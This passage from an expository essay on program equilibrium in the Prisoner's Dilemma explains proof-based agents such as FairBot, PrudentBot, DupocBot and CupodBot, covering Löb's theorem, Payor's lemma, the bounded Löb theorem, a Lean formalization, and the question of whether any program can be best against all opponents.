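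2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). If PA proves both statements, both programs find the proofs they are looking for.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This joins line 3 to line 2.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

So PA proves that both programs cooperate, both searches succeed, and each player gets 2.

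A similar argument can't show that both programs defect. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. The argument for defection would require PA to prove that if PA proves FairBot₁ defects, then FairBot₂ defects. But FairBot₂ defects only if PA has no proof that FairBot₁ cooperates, and PA can't prove that any statement lacks a proof.

Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. A player who switches to another program can't get more than 2, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot in this way to derive a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

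### What proofs gain over comparing texts

The only fact the five lines use about each program is that it cooperates if PA proves that the other does. Column can add comments to his FairBot, rename its variables or write it in another programming language without changing the result. The two programs can even use different schemes for encoding statements as numbers, a difference that would make two CliqueBots defect against each other. Neither player has to agree on a text beforehand, or even know that the other has had the same idea.

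The two programs don't need the same proof system either. It is enough that Löb's theorem holds for some common core S, that both systems prove everything S proves, and that S can prove that they do. If S proves that FairBot₂ cooperates, then FairBot₁'s system proves it too, so FairBot₁ cooperates. The argument therefore works inside S, with □ now meaning "provable in S".

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues pair a FairBot that uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both systems include PA, and that shared core is enough for the two to cooperate. But a FairBot needs a sound proof system to be safe against every opponent, and the second one's extra axiom is false. Suppose its opponent is the formula "PA is inconsistent". This opponent defects because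 the formula is false, but the second FairBot's system proves that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets −1.

Proof-based programs can also cooperate with simulating ones, as Oesterheld shows for FairBot and his ε-grounded FairBot. The ε-grounded program either cooperates outright or copies what FairBot does, so it is certain to cooperate if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the ε-grounded program is certain to cooperate. Such a proof would therefore make both programs cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies again.

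### PrudentBot's second test

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, because PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot's owner gets 2, although she would have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw. They designed PrudentBot to cooperate with FairBot and with itself while defecting against CooperateBot:

```
def prudent_bot(opponent, me):
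    if (provable("opponent cooperates with me")
            and provable_in_PA1("opponent defects against DefectBot")):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The first test is FairBot's, so PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason. The second requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, the program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates with everyone. The results against four opponents, with FairBot's for comparison, are:

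| Opponent | Opponent's action against PrudentBot | PrudentBot's action | PrudentBot's payoff | FairBot's payoff against the same opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | D | 3 | 2 |
| DefectBot | D | D | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | C | C | 2 | 2 |

The second test needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, but PA+1 can, so PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The same reasoning shows that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, FairBot and PrudentBot itself would both fail the second, and two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

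Once FairBot has passed the second test, only the first remains, so PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does, so this is the situation in line 1 of the proof for two FairBots. PA can prove that the PA+1 proof exists, so the rest of the argument applies unchanged.

PA+1 is the weakest system that works for these opponents, but some programs much like FairBot still fail PrudentBot's second test. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) describes one that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. It can't be exploited, and it cooperates with copies of itself. It also defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot defects against the program.

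Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot could use a much stronger system for its second test. They define PA+2 as PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and define higher systems the same way. With PA+2 in its second test, PrudentBot would cooperate with the commenter's program. A stronger system allows PrudentBot to cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe, because the first test still requires a proof that the opponent cooperates.

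### Is it right to defect against CooperateBot?

Barasz and colleagues disagree with the many people who would credit FairBot for cooperating with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. They say it is too tempting to think of the programs as people. In their example, you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out, which would infect your friends and help the virus spread. The virus could mutate and make you far sicker, with a small chance of causing an outbreak in a hospital, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs can be set up as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody would feel obliged to infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating.

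The obvious objection is that CooperateBot, unlike the virus, has an owner, who gets −1 instead of 2 when PrudentBot defects. Barasz and colleagues partly address this in a footnote, where they point out that if someone cared about viruses as much as about her friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. On this view, the payoffs should already include whatever concern Row has for Column, so if she still gains by defecting, she has no further reason to cooperate.

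That answer works if Row cares only about the outcome, but not if she thinks cooperation deserves cooperation in return, whatever the outcome is worth. Barasz and colleagues also grant that a virus would be worth negotiating with if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. PrudentBot's second test checks for this kind of responsiveness in the opponent's program, but can't detect it in the program's owner. Column may have submitted CooperateBot because he expected Row to submit FairBot, in which case his choice did depend on hers, even though his program's action doesn't.

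The mathematical results don't depend on whether a player should exploit CooperateBot. FairBot and PrudentBot are both unexploitable, and each cooperates with itself and with the other. A player who doesn't want to exploit CooperateBot can submit FairBot.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a larger family that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on which statements about its opponent's actions are provable. The statements may concern what the opponent does against the agent itself or against certain simpler modal agents. Writing [X(Y)] for "X cooperates with Y", ¬ for "not", ↔ for "if and only if" and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the two definitions are:

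- FairBot: [FB(X)] ↔ □[X(FB)]
- PrudentBot: [PB(X)] ↔ □[X(PB)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB)])

Here ¬□⊥ states that PA is consistent, so the last part of PrudentBot's formula means that PA proves that if PA is consistent, X defects against DefectBot. This is the same as proving in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot.

An agent that considers only the opponent's action against itself has rank 0. FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot all have rank 0, while PrudentBot has rank 1 because it also considers what the opponent does against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that no rank-0 agent can match PrudentBot in achieving mutual cooperation with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Suppose PA proves that some rank-0 agent X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that this proof exists, and hence that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. X's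 action depends only on what PA proves about the opponent's action against X, so X can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

#### How to compute the result of a match

When two modal agents meet, each one's action depends on the other's, and such circular definitions can have no solution or more than one. For example, there is no solution if p has to be true exactly when p is false, and there are two if p has to be true exactly when p is true. Barasz and colleagues mention earlier work that looked for consistent pairs of actions and found several such pairs or none in many interesting cases.

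Modal agents avoid it because every statement about the opponent's action is inside a box. Substituting one agent's formula into the other's gives a condition of the form "p if and only if φ(p)", where p appears on the right only inside boxes. By the fixed-point theorem of provability logic, any such condition has a solution that doesn't mention p, and PA proves that all its solutions are equivalent. When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, the condition is p ↔ □p, and the solution is "true". The result of a match between modal agents therefore depends only on their formulas.

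The solution is easy to calculate with Kripke semantics, which assigns boxed statements truth values in a set of "possible worlds". For matches between modal agents, we can number the worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on, and count □A as true in a world if A is true in every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed statement is true there. The table shows what the first agent in each match does in each world.

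| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

The agent's real action is the one its row settles on. In the second row, FairBot cooperates in world 0 because □[DB(FB)] is automatically true there. But DefectBot defects in world 0, so from world 1 on the boxed statement is false and FairBot defects. The fourth row takes one step longer to settle because PrudentBot's formula has one box inside another. Every match between modal agents settles after finitely many worlds, so a computer can work out the result even though the agents search infinitely many proofs. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that does this efficiently.

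#### Why only behaviour matters

Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if PA proves, for every opponent, that the two take the same action against it. They then prove that a modal agent always takes the same action against behaviourally equivalent opponents. Its action depends only on what PA proves about the opponent's actions, and PA proves the same things about the actions of behaviourally equivalent opponents.

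CliqueBot lacks this robustness. It treats an exact copy of itself differently from a reworded program that provably does the same thing, so it isn't a modal agent. Modal agents also avoid the difficulty that Rice's theorem creates for looser text comparisons, because they only look for particular proofs about their opponent and never have to decide whether two programs have the same policy. However, a modal agent may treat two programs with the same policy differently if PA can't prove that they are equivalent.

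### Payor's lemma

The proof that two FairBots cooperate doesn't show much about why they do. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* describes following the argument without being able to imagine a player who reasons that way. A commenter on Andrew Critch's post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) has a related complaint. The commenter wants agents that consider how their cooperation would affect the opponent and then choose to cooperate, and thinks Löb's theorem is a poor model of this.

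Critch's post offers a different route, using a lemma by James Payor:

If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), x stands for "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is "trustworthy" if □x → x holds, which means that if it can verify that it will cooperate, then it will. The lemma's assumption is that a group which can verify its own trustworthiness cooperates. The proof takes six lines, each of which PA proves:

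1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, it is true whether or not PA proves it.
2. □x → □(□x → x). This puts both sides of line 1 inside a box.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. This joins line 2 to line 3.
5. □(□x → x). PA has proved line 4, so it also proves that line 4 is provable.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses two rules about the box. First, if PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. Second, if PA proves both A → B and A, it proves B, and PA can verify this. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, a broad class of logics that obey these rules. The proof of Löb's theorem also needs the self-referential sentence L and the principle that PA can verify its own proofs (□A → □□A). By Critch's count, a proof of cooperation takes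 about six lines using Payor's lemma and about eighteen if it starts by proving Löb's theorem.

Critch applies the lemma to groups of three agents. Each agent cooperates if its own proof system proves the statement "if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". Together, the three agents' rules satisfy the lemma's assumption when "provable" means "provable in all three systems", so everyone cooperates.

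#### Is it a new kind of program?

For two players, the corresponding program cooperates if PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) calls this program the Payorian FairBot. The conditional is also true when the opponent would cooperate anyway, so the Payorian FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, just as FairBot does.

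*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* restates the rule in terms of betrayal, which happens when a program defects even though PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The Payorian FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent won't betray it. Suppose two such programs meet, and PA proves that the first cooperates. A program that cooperates can't betray anyone, so PA also proves that the first won't betray the second, and the second therefore cooperates. This means that the second never betrays the first. PA can prove this, so the first program cooperates. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that the second cooperates too.

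The argument is shorter and easier to follow, but the program is not new. Let A be the statement that the program cooperates and B the statement that its opponent does. The Payorian rule is A ↔ □(□A → B), while FairBot's is A ↔ □B. FairBot's rule follows from the Payorian one in a few lines of provability logic, and the converse follows with Löb's theorem. The two programs therefore behave identically against every opponent. The 2026 post on Kripke frames now has a follow-up titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, and Payor added a note to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) that his constructions may be closer to using Löb's theorem than he had thought.

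Payor's lemma may matter more for agents that deal in probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that Löb's theorem has no good counterpart for such agents. A person can be nearly certain that her belief about x is accurate without thinking x likely, for instance if she is confident that x is false. The two rules behind Payor's lemma look easier to adapt to probabilities. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* presents a probabilistic version, though its author later called the post's framing "somewhat confused". If such a version is correct, the Payorian FairBot and the original might behave differently in the probabilistic setting, because the proof that they behave alike depends on Löb's theorem.

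## Do the proofs survive limits on proof length?

A program that has to act can't search every proof in PA, as FairBot does. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit of k characters on the length of the proof:

```
def dupoc_bot(opponent, me, k):
    if provable_within(k, "opponent cooperates with me"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

DupocBot always halts, because there are only finitely many strings of at most k characters. It is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. But a true statement may have no proof short enough. If k is 10, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof that CooperateBot cooperates fits in ten characters. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough to prove facts this simple.

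Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if k is large enough, although the limit seems to rule this out. The argument for defection is that each copy cooperates only if it proves that the other does, which depends on the other proving that the first does, and so on. A proof that followed this chain would never end, so it wouldn't fit in k characters however large k was, and both programs would run out of proofs to search and defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom gave the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. In later talks to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% predicted defection.

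Löb's theorem implies that a proof of cooperation exists, but it doesn't limit the proof's length, so the proof might not fit within k. Raising k to make room changes the statement to be proved, because k is part of DupocBot's code, and that might make the proof longer too.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch proved a version of the theorem that keeps track of length. Let S be the proof system, and write □ₙA for "A has a proof in S of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that a program can compute from k. The parametric bounded Löb's theorem, which appeared in a journal in 2019, is:

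If S proves that, for every k, □ₙp(k) → p(k), where n = f(k), then there is some number K such that S proves p(k) for every k > K.

Critch makes four assumptions about S:

- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k in about log k characters. In binary, a million takes 20 digits.
- S allows abbreviations, so a proof has to spell out a long expression only once.
- If a statement has a proof of n characters, S can prove that it does in at most E(n) characters, where E is some computable function.

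The limit f(k) must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical proof systems, because a machine can check a proof in time proportional to its length. In that case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

The proof follows that of the original theorem, but with a limit on proof length at each step. It uses a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays far below f(k).

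1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. S can then prove, in at most E(g(k)) characters, that the proof exists. Combining the two gives a proof of p(k), which is shorter than f(k) once k is large enough.
3. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is true if it has a proof that short. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, p(k) is true. This is what ψ(k) states, so S has proved ψ(k) for every large k.
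4. Step 3 is a single proof of fixed length that covers all large k at once. Applying it to a particular k means writing that number into the last line, which adds about log k characters. For large k, the result fits within g(k).
5. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters, and by step 3, p(k) is true.

Step 4 is the reason that raising k helps. Doubling k adds one binary digit to the proof and doubles the room for it.

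Let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot with limit k cooperates with a copy of itself, and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and the program cooperates, so p(k) is true. S can verify this for every k from the code. By the theorem, two DupocBots cooperate whenever k is above some threshold, and each player gets 2. The proof they find uses the self-referential sentence ψ(k) instead of following the endless chain.

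Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different limits. A proof about a long opponent may itself be long, so each program raises its limit by an amount that depends on the length of the opponent's code. If the work of checking a proof is proportional to the proof's length, an increase of seven times the square of the code's length meets his condition. Any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof within these limits cooperate with each other, as long as both values of k are large enough.

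### Why nobody runs the search

The theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Barasz and colleagues' method for computing the result of a match doesn't give it either, because it assumes unlimited proof searches. Critch and colleagues pose the open problem of extending that method to compute the proof length each search needs.

The simplest form of the search, which tries every string of printable characters in order, is also too slow to be practical. Python defines 100 printable characters, so there are 10²⁰ strings of ten characters. A machine that checked a billion strings a second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all, and even a proof that DefectBot defects takes more than ten characters.

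Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whatever order the programs search for proofs in. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But the right proof depends on the details of both programs, so a prepared proof works only for opponents the programmer had in mind. This brings back some of the need for prior agreement that proofs were supposed to remove. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with a cleverer search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave open how much the bots' code could differ. For now, researchers prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

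### The program that seems nicer

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's default. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues graded its match against a copy of itself "difficult".

CupodBot defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other and get 0 each, although CupodBot looks more likely than DupocBot to achieve mutual cooperation. If there is a short enough proof that CupodBot defects against its copy, it finds the proof and defects. Bounded Löb's theorem therefore applies to its defection just as it did to DupocBot's cooperation. When k is too small for any useful proof, both programs fall back on their defaults,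 so two CupodBots get 2 each and two DupocBots get 0 each.

Critch and colleagues draw a lesson from this for institutions that open their rules and records to each other. If each will cooperate once it is confident that the other will, a signed statement that both will cooperate can make itself true. But if each cooperates only because it lacks evidence against the other, greater openness can lead both to defect. They advise institutions to adopt the first disposition before opening up. This lesson is an analogy and doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem applies only to agents that can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about the effort this takes, and Critch and colleagues say other agents shouldn't be expected to behave as it describes.

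However, the result doesn't require certainty about the opponent. A probabilistic version of DupocBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it itself cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least one half, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

### Programs that prove conditionals

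DupocBot needs a proof that its opponent cooperates before it will cooperate itself. CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", needs only a proof of at most k characters that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only after proving this conditional. Its cooperation then makes the "if" part true, so the opponent must cooperate as well.

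Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate, because the conditional each must prove has the same statement on both sides, which makes the proof trivial. Showing that CIMCIC and DupocBot cooperate requires bounded Löb's theorem. Let A be the statement that CIMCIC cooperates and B the statement that DupocBot does. CIMCIC searches for a proof of A → B, and DupocBot searches for a proof of A. A proof of "A and B" can be turned into either of these proofs by adding a few lines. So if "A and B" has a proof of at most k/2 characters, both programs can find the proofs they need within their length limits, and both cooperate. The theorem then applies with f(k) = k/2, and for large k each player gets 2.

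Conditionals can also mislead people who use them to design agents. DIMCID, short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", is meant to avoid exploitation. It defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues pose its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise and give mutual cooperation as the answer.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that this answer is wrong for large k. In logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects can be extended, with a few more characters, into a proof of the conditional DIMCID is searching for. If the extended proof is short enough, DIMCID finds it and defects. Bounded Löb's theorem then implies that DIMCID does defect. The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent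 does, so for large k DIMCID defects against everyone, including CooperateBot, whose owner gets −1.

### What happens when C and D change places

Three of the ten open problems in the 2022 paper are to find the outcome of a match between two given programs. The DIMCID result solves one of them by showing that DupocBot and DIMCID both defect. Another is DupocBot against CupodBot, where Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions but doesn't prove it, because the assumptions about S don't guarantee that a proof about cooperation is as long as the corresponding proof about defection.

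Duclaux and colleagues make the symmetry exact by choosing S to be PA with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. S includes this axiom in both orders. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof in S therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

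The programs need the same treatment. A sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by its code number, and an ordinary numeral would stay the same when the constants were swapped. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program with an expression that contains the constants. Swapping the constants then turns the name of a program into the name of its mirror image, which is the same program with C and D swapped throughout its code.

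Exchanging C and D throughout a match between DupocBot and CupodBot turns each bot into the other, which gives the same match with the players' seats reversed. Every proof search succeeds or fails as before, and every action becomes its opposite, so the two bots must take opposite actions. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it can't cooperate while CupodBot defects. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, and their owners get 3 and −1.

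The argument does not require estimating proof lengths, so the result holds for every k, whereas the results from bounded Löb's theorem hold only for large k. But the proof relies on the symmetry that Duclaux and colleagues built into S, so the original conjecture remains unproved for systems that treat the two actions differently.

### A machine-checked version

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, as the DIMCID exercise shows. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. The work took about two months and runs to about 159,000 lines. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and language models wrote most of the code. Readers don't have to trust the models, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof. But the kernel can't check that the definitions capture what people mean by a program,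 a match or the length of a proof. Ten definitions matter for that question, and they build on an existing Lean library of mathematical logic.

About 96,000 of the lines deal with a single assumption. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length S needs to prove that a proof exists is proportional to the length of that proof. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a weaker bound for their S, a polynomial of degree 16. Despite its high degree, this bound is sufficient because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k eventually falls far below k. Cooperation between two DupocBots is therefore a theorem about a fully specified system, with no remaining assumption about proof lengths, though how large k must be is still unknown.

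### When a failed search is hard to prove

In the match between DupocBot and CupodBot, DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof of at most k symbols. CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects only because their searches fail.

When a search fails, S can always prove that it fails by checking every possible proof of up to k symbols, but the resulting proof may be much longer than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that S sometimes can't prove the failure in k symbols. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. Since S is sound, there is no such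 proof, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. S can prove that AntiBot defects by proving that the search fails, but that proof must be longer than k symbols.

The same difficulty can leave the result of an ordinary match unknown. CupodTrollBot cooperates with everyone except CupodBot:

```
def cupod_troll_bot(opponent, me, k):
    if provable_within(k, "opponent is CupodBot with limit k"):
        return "D"
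    return "C"
```

Suppose CupodTrollBot plays DupocBot, with the same k for both programs. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. DupocBot isn't CupodBot, so no such proof exists, and CupodTrollBot cooperates at every k. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates. To do that, it has to prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, meaning that the false statement "DupocBot is CupodBot" has no proof of at most k symbols.

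That is almost the same as proving that S is consistent up to length k. Con(n) is the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. A contradiction implies every statement, including "DupocBot is CupodBot", so if S had a proof of a contradiction a little shorter than k, CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. Proving that the search fails therefore proves that S has no such proof. So if DupocBot's proof fits within k symbols, S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols, for an n just below k.

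Duclaux and colleagues don't know whether S can do this, and call the question the bounded consistency problem. S can't prove its own consistency outright, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n by a finite check, so the open question is how short the proof can be. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. If ε were one half, that minimum would be 1,000 symbols when n is a million, which leaves plenty of room for a proof that fits. But if the shortest proof took 2n symbols, it would be too long for DupocBot.

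If the proof fits within DupocBot's length limit, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates, so DupocBot's player gets 3 and CupodTrollBot's gets −1. DupocBot would find the proof if its limit were sufficiently larger than CupodTrollBot's, but when two programs each have to prove that the other's search fails, they can't both have the larger limit.

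Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs and determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible matches, including matches between copies. The other nine depend on questions at least as hard as bounded consistency. PrudentBot's usefulness also depends on such questions. Without length limits, PrudentBot relies on the stronger system PA+1 to prove that an opponent's search fails. Their version makes both of its searches in S with the same limit k, and it defects against CooperateBot as intended. It cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy if the proofs that searches fail are at most k symbols long, and otherwise defects against both.

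## Is there a best program, and can it hurt to be readable?

No program does at least as well as every other program against every opponent. To see why, take any candidate X and let it play this opponent, which contains the text of X:

```
def spoiler_bot(opponent, me):
    return "D" if opponent == X else "C"
```

For any program X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Against this opponent, X's owner gets at most 0, but anyone who submits a different program that defects gets 3. This works even if X always defects, because the same program with a comment added is a different text. Barasz and colleagues, who give this construction, point out that a program can punish or reward any feature of another program's code.

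Economists had already found related limits. Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. This holds even if all the machines are economic optimisers. For example, suppose Row wins if the two actions match and Column wins if they differ. Column's program can run Row's program with Column's code as input and then do the opposite, so whatever answer Row's program gives is wrong. The problem does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to either action.

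Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, found that an algorithm can play rationally if the games belong to a natural class of solvable ones and the opponents also use rational algorithms. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other sets of games and opponents, but each set needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

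### TrollBot, JustBot and WaitFairBot

The opponent above relies on comparing texts, which a modal agent can't do because its action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's behaviour. So a best program might still exist among modal agents. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to this, each with an example.

TrollBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them and their owners get 0, while CooperateBot's owner gets 2. A program does even better if it cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will defect against it. It cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with it, and it defects against TrollBot for a payoff of 3. More generally, if two modal agents ever act differently against the same modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with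 the first and defects against the second, and another does the reverse.

JustBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same test, so the two always take the same action against the same opponent, and no modal agent can treat them differently. But a program that compares source code can cooperate with exact copies of FairBot and defect against everything else. JustBot cooperates with this program, which defects, so JustBot gets −1. A ranking based only on matches between modal agents would place JustBot level with FairBot, because those matches don't reveal this weakness.

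WaitFairBot comes in a version for each whole number K. With □ᴷ standing for K boxes in a row, its rule is:

[WFB(X)] ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(WFB)])

In the numbered worlds used to compute matches between modal agents, the first part is false from world 0 to world K, so WaitFairBot defects in those worlds, as DefectBot would. From world K+1 on, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated in every earlier world from K onward. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot does so in every world from some world onward. If K is large enough, the agent is already defecting by world K, so WaitFairBot never cooperates, and both players get 0.

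A stronger proof system only moves the failure to a later version of WaitFairBot. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) cooperates with the version for K, but not with the version for K+1. CooperateBot, by contrast, gets 2 against every version.

### Would anyone submit TrollBot?

Barasz and colleagues still consider PrudentBot "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, ignore predictions, and others, such as FairBot, respond to them sensibly. They don't expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise "naturally", but they leave open whether anyone can make that idea precise.

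A simplicity criterion can't exclude TrollBot and keep PrudentBot, because TrollBot's rule has one test and PrudentBot's has two. Another criterion counts a program as natural if a self-interested player might submit it. TrollBot gets 0 against FairBot, where another program would get 2, so nobody who expected FairBot would choose it. But a player who expected DefectBot could choose TrollBot without losing anything, since any program that defects against DefectBot gets the maximum of 0. To exclude TrollBot, one would have to say which opponents players can reasonably expect, and the word "naturally" was supposed to settle that.

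### Judging agents only on fair problems

Decision theorists face the same difficulty, since for any decision theory there could be a predictor that punishes its followers. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) concedes that no theory can win in every setting and proposes judging theories on fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds to which boxes the agent will take, whatever its reasons. A problem in which the predictor scans the agent's brain and punishes it for following causal decision theory is unfair. The paper claims that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals on fair problems when the agent's beliefs are accurate, but it does not formally define fairness.

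A footnote in the paper shows why fairness is hard to define. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent that follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The punishment depends only on the action, yet the original agent can never avoid it, while agents that follow other theories might. A better comparison would require each agent to act differently from a copy of itself. But nobody has a general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

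Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* (2017) uses a slightly wider definition, under which payoffs may depend on the agent's choices and policies but not directly on its algorithm. A problem that pays $10 for choosing X is fair, but it would be unfair if it paid only agents that choose X because it comes first in the alphabet.

TrollBot is fair on Yudkowsky's definition because it responds to its opponent's policy. The narrower definition excludes it because the behaviour it checks belongs to a different match, the opponent's match against DefectBot. That definition also excludes PrudentBot, one of the most useful programs in this literature, because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot based on how CooperateBot behaves in a different match.

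Fairness also excludes much of what readable code makes possible. CliqueBot is unfair because it defects against a reworded copy of itself. The programs used in Tennenholtz's folk theorem are unfair too. Even DupocBot is unfair, although it isn't designed to reward or punish any style of programming. It cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against a program that always cooperates after a calculation too complicated to analyse within k characters. The two opponents have the same policy, but DupocBot can verify only CooperateBot's cooperation. A player choosing a program needs to know that its code should be easy to analyse, but she can't learn this from a standard limited to fair problems.

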